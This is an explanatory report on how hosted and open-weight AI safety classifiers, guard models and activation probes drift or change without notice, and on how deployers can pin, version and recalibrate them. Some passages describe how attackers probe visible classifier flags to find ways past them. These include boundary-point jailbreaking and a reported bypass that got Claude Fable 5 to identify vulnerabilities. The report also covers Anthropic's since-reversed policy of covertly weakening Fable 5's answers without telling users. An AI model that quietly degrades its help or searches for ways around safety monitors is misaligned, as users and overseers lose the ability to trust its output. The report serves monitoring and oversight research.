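Standard-tier users also have to choose a guardrail profile, such as us.guardrail.v1:0. AWS presented these profiles in 2025 as a way to control "model versioning and future upgrades", but the "v1", whatever it stands for, did not change when the classifiers did. In June 2026, seven months after the code upgrade, every profile listed in AWS's *Supported Regions for cross-Region guardrail inference* still ended in v1:0. That page describes profiles only as a way to route requests between regions.

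A newer Bedrock interface has no guardrail versions. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes it as a way to run single checks at any step of an agent's work. It returns numerical scores, to which the deployer applies its own thresholds. The specification, AWS's *InvokeGuardrailChecks*, has no field for a guardrail version or a model version in either the request or the reply. The deployer therefore fully controls the thresholds but can't keep the scores fixed, or even log which model produced them.

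### What the date in an Azure request covers

Every request to Azure AI Content Safety includes a date that identifies the API version. Microsoft's *Text Operations* gives it as 2024-09-01. The API version covers the fields a program may send, the values they may take and the structure of the reply. Neither the request nor the reply has a field for the classifier's version. Microsoft's *QuickStart* still gave the same date as the current version in April 2026, so the interface had been stable for nineteen months, but users can't tell from the date whether the classifier had been stable too.

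Even the interface is not always completely fixed. In 2025 Microsoft warned customers of its Azure OpenAI service that new objects could appear in replies without a new API version, and advised them to read only the parts they need.

Microsoft does let customers pin the classifier in a related product, Azure Language's detector for personal data, which many companies use to mask names and account numbers. The documentation distinguishes the API version, which sets the format, from the model version, defined as "the underlying machine learning algorithm and trained weights". Customers must specify an API version in every request and may also specify a model version. A hospital could keep masking patients' names with the September 2023 model while it tests the May 2026 one, since Microsoft still supports both.

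For personal data in text, the latest generally available API version and the latest generally available model version are both 2026-05-01. The date in the request address sets only the API version, though a developer may believe that it also pins the model. If the separate field for the model version is empty, the service uses the latest generally available model and will switch to the next one when that is released.

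Google Cloud's *Version history* records that Google added a model-version field to its text moderation request in July 2024. This shows that a hosted classifier can have such a field if the provider keeps old models running, so its absence from Content Safety is a design choice.

### Pinning a downloaded model by its hash

A deployer that downloads an open-weight guard model, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, can pin it without the provider's help. The deployer records a cryptographic hash of the weights it tested, and its servers load only files with a matching hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, and changing a single byte of the file gives a completely different result.

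This protects against an intruder who tampers with the file and a supplier who uploads new weights under the old name. It is also a stronger guarantee than a hosted snapshot because the deployer can check it, whereas customers using a snapshot have to trust that the name still refers to the same weights.

A matching hash shows only that the file is the same. The file may have been bad from the start, and several things outside it can still change the verdicts.

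For a model that takes a written policy as input, the policy text matters most. If an employee adds "unless the user is a medical professional" to a rule about drug doses, the model may start passing messages it used to flag, even though its weights haven't changed. The deployer should therefore store the policy with its own version number and hash. The deployer should do the same for the tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model, and for the template that arranges the policy and the message into one prompt.

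The inference software, which runs the model, can also affect decisions. It may round the weights to save memory, or cut off long inputs at a different point after an update. The order of additions also matters slightly. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A different graphics chip or batch size can change the order, which may change the verdict on an item very close to the threshold. If the model writes out its reasoning and picks words partly at random, two runs on the same machine can also give different verdicts.

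A deployer can control most of this by pinning the whole software environment, turning off random sampling and keeping the hashes and settings in one record. Rerunning a few hundred stored prompts after any change will show whether the record is missing something.

A pinned model, like any frozen safeguard, keeps missing new jailbreaks, and only its deployer can replace it. Attackers can download the same weights and test prompts in private until they find one that passes. A team that pins a model therefore needs someone responsible for following new releases and deciding when to switch.

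### Semantic versioning for classifiers

Many software projects use semantic versioning, in which a version number such as 2.4.1 lists the major, minor and patch numbers in that order. Developers raise the major number for a change that can break programs built on the old version, the minor number when they add something compatible, and the patch number when they fix a bug without breaking anything. A user on 2.4.1 should therefore be able to install 2.4.2 without changing their own code, but may have to change it for 3.0.0.

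Classifiers fit this scheme badly if "break" refers only to the interface. Take an invented case in which a provider retrains a moderation model and keeps every field the same. A deployer blocks prompts that score 0.70 or higher, and tests both models on 10,000 harmless and 100 harmful prompts:

| Model and threshold | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Old model at 0.70 | 100 | 78 |
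| New model at 0.70 | 400 | 92 |
| New model at 0.85 | 80 | 84 |

With the threshold at 0.85, the new model blocks more harmful prompts than the old model did and fewer harmless ones. But the deployer's code still sets the threshold at 0.70, where four times as many innocent users get a refusal. Under interface-only rules, the provider could have released the new model as a patch.

Recalibration solves that problem, but an improvement can also break a product in a way that no threshold can fix. AWS's *Code domain support* lists prompts that the upgraded Bedrock filter detects as sexual content. One is a request to complete a short Python function that extracts all films with nudity from a collection. Many companies would be happy to block this request, but it is ordinary work for a film archive whose staff write such scripts to add age ratings. AWS doesn't say how the filter treated this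 prompt before the upgrade. If the filter allowed it, the archive's coding assistant stopped being able to help with these scripts on the day of the upgrade, although neither its code nor its guardrail settings had changed.

A version number for a classifier should therefore depend on decisions as well as on the interface. A workable scheme could look like this:

| Number | Changes that raise it | What the deployer should do |
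|---|---|---|
| Major | Removing or redefining a field or category; changing a default that affects decisions; retraining or a policy change that exceeds published limits on changed decisions | Re-test and recalibrate before switching |
| Minor | A new category or language that stays off until the deployer turns it on; retraining within the limits | Read the notice and check a sample |
| Patch | Faster servers, clearer error messages and other changes that leave every decision on the test set the same | Accept automatically |

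The provider should state the limits as numbers and publish them in advance. It might allow a minor release to turn at most 0.5% of all test items from right to wrong, which researchers call the negative flip rate. It should also set a limit for each important group of prompts, such as medical questions or messages in Spanish, because the overall rate can be small even when one group changes a lot. In the invented case, the new model wrongly blocks at least 300 harmless prompts that the old one passed. That is about 3% of the 10,100 test prompts, so the release would be a major one.

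A provider that returns raw scores can't know which thresholds its customers use. It would have to check the limits at several thresholds, such as 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and a customer with an unusual threshold would still need to run its own test.

Under these rules, the retraining that cut fallbacks on Fable 5's biology requests by about 85% would almost certainly have been a major release, even though most users had reason to welcome it. AWS could have made its code upgrade a minor release by adding a switch that was off by default.

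Providers may object that nearly every retraining would then count as major, and that customers would stop paying attention once a classifier reached version 31. This could well happen with a provider that retrains every week. The provider could release fewer major versions by grouping several improvements into one, or by training the new model to preserve the old one's correct decisions. If it can do neither, customers can at least tell roughly how often they need to test from the high version number.

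Urgent fixes are more difficult because a provider that learns of a dangerous jailbreak can't give every customer a month to re-test, and the new classifier may well block many harmless prompts at first. The provider should still raise the major number, because that number indicates how much has changed, not how quickly customers must accept it. The provider can explain the urgency in the notice and limit the old version to customers whose products don't carry the risk.

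Semantic versioning also assumes that users can stay on the old version for a while. If a provider moves all its customers from 3.2 to 4.0 at once, the customers know more about the change than users of an alias would, but they have no more control over it.

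## Classifiers that change without notice

A hosted classifier can also change without a new version number or an announcement, and customers may find out only if they happen to score the same text twice. Researchers have measured this best for the Perspective API, a free web service that scores text for toxicity. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run it since 2017 and will close it at the end of 2026. Publishers such as the New York Times used it in their comment systems, and at its peak it processed 500 million requests a day (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*).

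### Rescoring old text with Perspective

In 2020, researchers published RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, along with Perspective's toxicity scores. They split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation so that others could test whether a language model completes the prompt in a toxic way. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same text with Perspective for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), counting a prompt as toxic if it scored above 0.5.

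| | Published in 2020 | Rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average prompt score | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. These counts imply a 46% drop in toxic prompts, although the paper's text gives 49%.

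Many of the reversals look like corrected mistakes. The toxicity score for the start of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" (IoT is the Internet of Things) from 0.78 to 0.02. Among prompts newly classified as toxic, the biggest rises were for slurs and compound obscenities that the older model had missed. But these are the most extreme examples in each direction, and nobody labelled the whole set by hand, so the study can't give a false-positive rate for either version or show that the new one was better overall.

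For a website that blocks comments, the lesson is uncomfortable. A site that set its threshold at 0.5 in 2020 and never touched its code would by 2023 have let through nearly half of the prompts it once blocked. A more lenient threshold wouldn't have helped, since the number of full sentences scoring 0.75 or more fell by 79%. Perspective's other scores moved too. The distribution of "threat" scores shifted by 0.189, about twice as far as toxicity. (This is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which scores would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one.)

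These percentages probably overstate the effect on an ordinary comment section, because the dataset draws 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale. Most web text is harmless, so the top quarter contained a lot of harmless text that the old model had scored too high. A new model that makes different mistakes would lower many of those scores even if it were no more accurate.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Two models each flag 90% of toxic sentences and 1% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are unrelated:

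| | Old model flags | New model also flags |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 toxic sentences | 9,000 | 8,100 |
| 1,000,000 harmless sentences | 10,000 | 100 |
| Total | 19,000 | 8,200 |

The new model passes 57% of the 19,000 sentences that the old one flagged, although the two are equally accurate. It also flags 10,800 sentences that the old one passed, so the total stays at 19,000. A dataset with only a small sample of the passed text would miss most of those 10,800. Successive versions of a real classifier share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but it could still account for part of the imbalance between 10,000 and 232.

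It can't account for changes in text that nobody had selected by score, which Pozzobon and colleagues also found. In April 2023, they rescored the stored output of 37 language models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark launched less than six months earlier. HELM had scored each model's text when it added the model, so its ranking could mix scores from different versions of Perspective. Rescoring changed the toxic fraction, the share of generated texts that Perspective classifies as toxic, for 13 models and changed the rank of 24 models on that measure.

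The toxicity score of OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 0.107 to 0.090, which moved it from 35th to 23rd in a ranking that starts with the least toxic model. One of Microsoft's models stayed at 0.096 but dropped two places because other models' scores fell. Most scores changed only slightly, and the least toxic models hardly moved. When a benchmark ranks 37 models with closely spaced scores, even a small change in the classifier can make the order wrong.

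A larger change affected UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic. Its published score was 33.2%, but the same generated text scored 23.6% a few months later. The score is the highest toxicity among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over all prompts, so lower is better. The UDDIA paper had compared its result with rival methods' scores taken from an older paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods together, UDDIA did worse relative to its rivals than it had in print. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that explained the drop in UDDIA's score.

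Jigsaw had a mailing group for announcements, but it told users that it couldn't notify them of every model update and that scores might change unannounced. Users also had no way to request an older model. Hartmann and colleagues accept that retraining was warranted because slurs and coded language evolve, but they object that Jigsaw retrained without providing a changelog or a version that users could pin.

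The study has only two sets of scores, from 2020 and 2023, so it can't show whether a site's blocking changed overnight or drifted over two years. But the HELM and UDDIA results suggest that at least one change came late in that period.

### Two reports from Azure customers

There is much less public evidence on silent changes in commercial AI filters, and most of it is customers' complaints. Donoher (2025), in *Updates to content filtering?*, described one such change on Microsoft's question-and-answer site in August 2025. His company's software used GPT-4 on Azure to turn incident reports into structured data. In July the content filter had blocked the same prompt about 60% of the time for suspected self-harm, probably because the reports described injuries. Some weeks later the prompt passed consistently, with the same model and filter settings.

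Chance is an unlikely explanation if Donoher tried often enough, but he doesn't give the number of attempts. If the filter still stopped 60% of attempts, three in a row would get through about 6% of the time, and ten in a row about 1 time in 10,000.

Even if something changed, it may not have been the classifier. Azure's filter checks the model's answers as well as the prompts. Answers vary from run to run, which might be why an identical prompt passed on some attempts but not others. If so, a change in GPT-4's answers could have stopped the flags. The filter also lets requests through when it fails, so an outage would have produced the success code Donoher reports, though an outage lasting through all his tests seems improbable.

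He asked Microsoft for a timeline of filter updates to compare with his results. The only answer in the thread came from a volunteer moderator, who wrote that the classifiers had no public changelog and that Microsoft could tune them without changing the API version. This fits Microsoft's documentation, but a volunteer can't confirm what Microsoft did in those weeks.

The second complaint came from an employee of LG Electronics in January 2026. According to *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, Azure's filter had previously blocked two Korean inputs as high-severity violence, but now rated them low and let them pass. One asked for the latest IT news and the other for news about the situation in Yemen. Both look harmless, so the lower rating was probably an improvement. The employee couldn't tell whether the filter had become more accurate, become too lenient, or had a temporary fault, and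 asked Microsoft which it was.

A moderator on Microsoft's external staff closed the case a week later. His summary describes the issue as sensitive prompts passing a filter with a high threshold, and recommends settings that blocked them. The customer accepted this as a solution. A setting can explain why a prompt passes, but it doesn't normally change the severity the classifier assigns. If the employee read the old ratings correctly, the drop is still unexplained. But the thread includes no saved reply from before the drop, so it doesn't show that Microsoft changed the model.

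The two cases show how little a customer can find out after Azure's classifiers change, but not how often the classifiers change. Donoher's team had been rewriting its prompt and looking at other models to solve a problem that then disappeared, and he worried that another "stealth" change would bring it back.

### The invisible safeguard in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one safeguard acted on requests without telling the user. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that its new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities). It said that flagged requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8 and that users would "be informed whenever this occurs".

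The post left out a fourth area, the development of frontier language models. Anthropic described the safeguard for this area only in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety and abilities. The safeguard covered requests for help with work such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for machine learning. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective and wouldn't tell the user. Anthropic has since replaced the original passage in the system card, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces it in full.

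Anthropic said it could rewrite the prompt, add steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction), or fine-tune a small number of parameters. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Anthropic had published the policy and the safeguard was there from the first day, so this wasn't strictly a silent update. But users had a similar problem. An engineer who got poor advice on training code couldn't tell whether Fable 5 had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had deliberately weakened the answer. Many people whose requests the safeguard never affected had the same doubt, because they couldn't rule out its involvement.

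Protests began within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, objected to losing access for his work in an "under the table fashion". Some critics opposed any restriction on AI research, while others mainly minded the concealment.

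The next day, Anthropic agreed to end the concealment. It told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that companies using the API would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, citing its ban on using Claude to build competing models and saying it didn't want to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States in AI hardware. A changelog entry of 11 June in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the new behaviour.

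*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement on X in which Anthropic explained its original choice. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives".

When users can see each flag, an attacker can reword a request until it is no longer flagged, and so learn roughly where the classifier's threshold lies. To catch dangerous requests even after rewording, the provider has to lower the threshold and accept more flags on harmless requests. If attackers never see the flags, the provider can set the threshold closer to the requests it wants to stop. Anthropic accordingly warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, but it didn't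 estimate how many.

One user had probably already encountered an example. In a comment on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, the user describes being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answers were good enough that the user wouldn't have noticed the switch without a message saying so.

That comment also points to the weakness in Anthropic's original position. Anthropic may well have been right that the invisible safeguard made few mistakes, but nobody outside the company could check. Users can't report a false positive they don't know about. If the safeguard had later grown to cover more kinds of research, nobody could have distinguished that from a general decline in the model. The visible version probably makes more mistakes, but users can count them and complain.

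### Speed and secrecy

Providers have serious reasons for changing a safeguard without announcing it. They may need to act before an attack spreads, and an announcement could help the attackers.

A provider that retrains and deploys a classifier in an emergency still has time to publish a short notice. AWS has a procedure for urgent changes to the rules it maintains for AWS WAF, a firewall that checks web traffic. It may bypass its normal release stages to deal with a critical security risk, but it still notifies subscribers as far ahead as it can, and again when deployment starts.

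Secrecy is harder to judge because a provider can hide two things, whether the safeguard flagged a particular request and whether the safeguard has changed. Anthropic's argument about probing concerns the first. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, an automated attack published by the UK's AI Security Institute. The attack repeatedly alters a prompt, using whether the classifier flagged each version to choose the next. Hiding the flags deprives the attack of the information it needs. Announcing that the classifier has changed would not reveal whether it flagged any particular prompt.

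Hiding the flags may not work for long against a capable attacker either. A well-funded laboratory could learn to recognize Fable 5's weakened answers by comparing its answers on restricted topics with its answers elsewhere. Readers of the same essay disagree about how easy this would be, since such a laboratory may never have seen the model's full ability in the restricted area. The essay also raises the question of why Anthropic doesn't hide flags from hackers and bioweapon makers if doing so is so effective. Anthropic's statement suggests the reason is that it had taken the time to make those safeguards robust enough to be visible.

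When a safeguard openly blocks requests, keeping its updates secret mostly affects honest customers. An attacker who keeps a collection of prompts can resend them every day and notice when the results change. A shop with a support chatbot could do the same, but is much less likely to.

An announcement can still help attackers. News of a fix implies that a trick worked until recently, and it may still work on another company's model or on an old version that some customers still use. News that a provider has relaxed a filter shows attackers where to try again. The argument for secrecy is also stronger for a detector that only reports suspicious accounts to the provider's staff. Its targets don't see its decisions, so an announcement might be their first sign that anyone is looking for them.

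Jigsaw's objection that it couldn't announce every update deserves some sympathy too, because customers would soon ignore daily notices about tiny changes. AWS's firewall changelog doesn't include every change to its lists of suspicious internet addresses, because the lists change too often, but it does include significant changes to the lists' sources. A classifier provider could similarly leave updates that change almost no decisions out of its changelog, provided it first measures how many decisions each update changes.

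But silence makes customers investigate changes that the provider could explain in a sentence, as Donoher's team did. It also weakens the pressure to fix mistakes, because false positives hurt business when customers can see them. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a routing company says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards' interventions. Anthropic cut those interventions substantially over the summer, as it had promised at launch, so the complaints may only have sped up the change. But customers would have complained far less about an invisible safeguard.

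For safeguards that block or reroute requests, the case for announcing updates therefore seems clearly stronger. The need for speed can justify publishing the notice on the day of the change, and the need for secrecy can justify leaving out the details, but neither justifies publishing no notice at all.

### Whether a notice gives the rule away

A useful notice would state when the safeguard changed, which category of requests is affected, and whether the safeguard became stricter or looser. If that were enough to reveal the detection rule, providers would have a good reason to stay silent. Several published notices allow a test:

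| Notice | Time of change | Category | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 June 2026 | Fable 5's return on 1 July | Cybersecurity | Stricter: blocks a reported bypass in over 99% of cases, and flags more harmless coding requests |
| Anthropic, 7 August 2026 | Same day | Biology | Looser: about 85% fewer fallbacks |
| Anthropic, 1 September 2026 | Same day, with Fable 5.1 | Cybersecurity | Looser: around 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code |
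| AWS, 8 December 2025 | Same day, as version 1.25 | One named firewall rule | Unclear: "improve detection" |

The June notice is the hardest test because it concerned a live attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. It names the category, says the new classifier will interrupt more ordinary debugging, and gives a success rate against the bypass. It leaves out the prompts that worked and the features the new classifier looks for. An attacker who reads it learns that one method has probably stopped working, but still has to search for another by trial and error.

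Anthropic was also specific when it relaxed its safeguards. In August it said that Fable 5 would still pass requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced in September that the new model could look for software vulnerabilities, but that penetration testing and exploit writing would still go to an Opus model. These statements give customers the policy they need to know without revealing how the classifier recognizes a toxicology question or which wording would get one past it.

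AWS follows a similar practice for its firewall rules. Its changelog goes back to November 2019, and AWS was still announcing new numbered versions in November 2026. It says it aims to publish enough for customers to use the rules, but nothing that would help attackers get around them. Attackers test firewall rules every day, so seven years of this practice is fairly good evidence that dated notices are compatible with security. The evidence isn't conclusive, since AWS hasn't published a comparison of attacks before and after its notices.

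A notice could still reveal too much if it named too narrow a category. If a provider announced that its filter now catches weapons instructions written as Welsh song lyrics, attackers would soon try the same trick on other providers. Deployers could work out which tests to run from a notice such as "Weapons, stricter, 3 March", which wouldn't spread the trick. The provider could publish the details after others had fixed the same gap.

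Direction is the hardest of the three to state well. "Improve detection" could mean that a rule catches more attacks, blocks fewer harmless requests, or both. Even "stricter" can be ambiguous. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable, so the classifier deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It also says that the safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Deployers need to know separately how a change affects harmful requests and how it affects harmless ones.

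Percentages can also mislead. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic says in one passage that its cyber safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, and in another that Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measures, because an intervention may also be correct. Part of the reduction came from Anthropic permitting searches for vulnerabilities that it used to block. A customer can't tell from the figure how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more permissive rule.

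Anthropic gave all three of its notices on the day of the change or the day before. Companies could use them to explain a sudden shift in a product's behaviour, but not to test for it beforehand. AWS also notifies its firewall customers only when deployment starts, but this matters less because AWS never alters a static version after release, and releasing a new one doesn't change the default. A customer can read the notice, try the new rules and switch a week later. Anthropic's August update applied to the existing Fable 5, so companies didn't have a week to test it before it took effect.

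## Why a fixed threshold fails when the model beneath it is replaced

A probe reads a language model's activations, so its decisions can change when a company moves its chatbot to a newer model, even if nobody edits the probe or its threshold. Researchers often check the probe by comparing its AUROC before and after the update, but the AUROC can stay almost the same while the probe flags fifteen times as many harmless prompts.

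### How a shift in scores changes the error rates

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a probe's scores for harmless and harmful prompts follow separate normal distributions, with means of 0 and 3 respectively and a standard deviation of 1 each. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

The company wants to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Since Φ(2.326) = 0.99, it sets the threshold at 2.326. The average harmful prompt scores 3 − 2.326 = 0.674 above the threshold, so the probe catches Φ(0.674) = 75% of harmful prompts.

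Now the company replaces the language model, and every score rises by 1.3. The threshold is then 2.326 − 1.3 = 1.026 above the average harmless prompt's score, and the probe flags 1 − Φ(1.026) = 15% of harmless prompts. If the new model instead lowers every score by 0.5, the average harmful prompt scores 2.5. This is 0.174 above the threshold, so detection drops to Φ(0.174) = 57%.

| | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
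|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Every score rises by 1.3 | 15.2% | 98% | 0.983 |
| Every score falls by 0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.983 |

The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The difference between their scores is normal with mean 3 and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. It is positive with probability Φ(3/√2) = Φ(2.121) = 0.983. A shift adds the same amount to both scores, so it changes neither the difference nor the AUROC.

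Stretching the scores has a similar effect. If the update multiplies every score by 1.3, the prompts stay in the same order and the AUROC stays at 0.983, but the probe now flags 1 − Φ(2.326/1.3) = 3.7% of harmless prompts.

When scores rise, the false-positive rate grows by a larger proportion if the threshold is strict. If every score rises by 0.27, a 1% false-positive rate doubles to 2%, while a 5% rate rises to about 8.5%, though the second increase adds more false alarms in total.

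A linear probe reads activations along a single direction, so a model update shifts its scores only if it moves the activations along that direction. When the movement is large, even a small fraction of it along that direction can be enough to change the probe's results. In one of Shire and Kim's experiments, fine-tuning a model on safety data moved the average activation for harmless prompts almost at right angles to the probe's direction (the cosine of the angle was 0.04), but the movement was so large that the probe's detection rate still rose by 27 percentage points.

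### Sixteen public model updates

To see how often this happens, Shire and Kim took 16 updates of open-weight models, including Mistral, Llama and Qwen. For each update, they trained linear probes on the older model to recognize harmful prompts, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and froze the probes and threshold. Then they ran the same prompts through the newer model. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, which makes 18 cases, or "cells". They also trained each probe five times and reshuffled the harmless prompts 1,000 times between setting the threshold and testing it, so the results don't depend on a single split.

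As before, a probe fails closed if its false-positive rate at least doubles and fails open if the rate falls by at least half.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 7, six of them from a base model to its chat version | 9, mostly from one chat model to the next |
| Cells | 9 | 9 |
| Failed closed | 8 | 2 |
| Failed open | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 6 |

The false-positive rate rose most when the chat version of Mistral-7B v0.1 replaced the base version. It went from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by 0.0058, from 0.9170 to 0.9112. No other cell's AUROC changed by more. On a separate set of 250 safe prompts, many of which contain alarming words, the share flagged by a probe at a nearby layer rose from 5% to 48%.

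In all ten cells that failed closed, the probe caught more harmful prompts than before but also raised more false alarms. The single cell that failed open is more worrying. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral's chat model, detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. A company would hardly expect such a small change in version number to halve detection. One cell can't show how common such losses are, though.

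Some updates did little or no damage. After the later training steps of two openly documented models, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, the false-positive rate was between 0.78 and 1.06 times its old value.

Three differences in method between the two phases could each explain part of why turning a base model into a chat model looks much riskier in the table than updating a chat model. In Phase 1, Shire and Kim gave every model the bare prompt, without the formatting that a chat model normally sees around a user's message. In Phase 2, they gave chat models that formatting. They also relied mainly on a different dataset in Phase 1, and they chose the updates by a rule fixed in advance only in Phase 2.

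How the probe reads the model also matters. Shire and Kim normally averaged activations over the prompt's tokens. When they repeated Phase 2 with probes that read only the last position, three cells failed open and none failed closed. They also had to choose new layers and probe settings, so the reading position may not be the only cause. A deployer so can't assume that an update will push its own probe in the direction these counts suggest.

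Some of the ten failures are clearer than others. Shire and Kim chose the cut-offs of double and half after seeing their first scores, and in four of the ten cells the range across reshuffles included 2. The exact cut-off doesn't matter for the large increases in the false-positive rate, such as the almost sevenfold rise for Google's Gemma 2 and the almost sixfold rise for the first training step of OLMo 2. With thresholds set for a 5% target, five of the 18 cells failed closed and one failed open. In the five cells that dropped out of the original ten, the false-positive rate had risen to between 2.1 and 3.2 times its old level, so this is the weaker relative effect from the invented example.

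The risk extends beyond linear probes. A small neural network used instead of a linear probe failed closed in seven of the nine Phase 1 cells.

### The two-moment model

Shire and Kim then asked whether such failures come from anything more complicated than sliding and stretching the scores. Their model uses only the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores, which statisticians call the first two moments (strictly, the standard deviation comes from the second). For a harmless prompt with the old score x, it gives the modelled new score

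f̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same quantities after it. The formula measures how far x was from the old average, stretches that distance by the change in spread, and adds it to the new average. In the invented example with the rise of 1.3, it turns an old score of 1.1 into 2.4, which is above the threshold of 2.326.

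The next step is to count the modelled scores that reach the old threshold and divide by the number of old scores that did. The result is a modelled change in the false-positive rate, which can be compared with the real change.

For Phase 2, Shire and Kim recorded their predictions about the model's accuracy before they had any evaluation scores. They tested it at several layers of each AI model, 63 cells in all. The modelled change was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 57 cells, compared with 46 for a simpler model that used only the change in the mean. Many cells had hardly moved, which makes them easy to get right. In the 22 that had moved, the full model was close in 17 and the simpler one in 9, so real updates often change the spread as well as the mean.

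The shift-and-scale model can explain a change but not forecast it, because μ₁ and σ₁ come from running the same prompts through the new model. Its success is still useful for repairs, because if an update mostly shifts and rescales the scores of harmless prompts, a new threshold can restore the false-positive rate without a new probe.

### Checks that need no new labels

A company that kept the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold can run them through the new model and see what happened to their scores. Shire and Kim turned this into a check that estimates the change in the false-positive rate:

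estimated change = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

The check divides the share of harmless prompts that would reach the threshold T after the update by the share that would reach it before, treating the scores as normally distributed in both cases. It raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the invented example, the ratio is 15.2% / 1.0%, or about 15.

They compared it with three alternatives. The first was a rule that raises an alarm if AUROC drops by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70, based on criteria from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). The second counted how many stored prompts reached the threshold before and after. The third was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a general statistical test of whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution.

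The comparison covered 156 "layer cells", each one Phase 1 update on one dataset at one layer. In an average reshuffle, the false-positive rate doubled or halved in 103 of them.

| Check | Damaged layer cells flagged | Undamaged layer cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

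The AUROC rule found two damaged layer cells and missed about a hundred. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found nearly all of them but also flagged almost half of the undamaged ones, because it responds to any change in the scores. If typical harmless scores move from 0.0 to 0.2 while the highest ones stay the same, the test may well flag the cell even though the probe's decisions haven't changed.

The direct count did about as well as the estimate. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, only about ten prompts reach the threshold, so a difference of a few prompts can change the count a lot. The estimate uses all 1,000 scores but assumes that the highest ones thin out as they would in a normal distribution, which may not be true. When Shire and Kim shifted scores artificially, the estimate still caught 95% of the damaging shifts but cleared only 57% of the rest. Both checks need only a single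 pass of the stored prompts through the new model, so there is little reason not to run both.

### Re-setting the threshold

If the rate has moved, the same prompts can supply a new threshold. For a 1% target and 1,000 prompts, the procedure is:

1. Keep the full text of the harmless prompts that set the original threshold. Their old scores alone are not enough.
2. After the update, run all of them through the new model and score them with the old probe.
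3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest and make the tenth-highest the new threshold. Ten of the 1,000 prompts, or 1%, now reach it (unless there are ties).
4. Measure the false-positive rate on other harmless prompts that had no part in step 3.

In the invented example, where every score rose by 1.3, re-setting the threshold would move it from 2.326 to 3.626. In all nine Phase 1 cells, re-setting brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Anyone who can change the stored prompts can influence the threshold, so the company has to protect those prompts from tampering.

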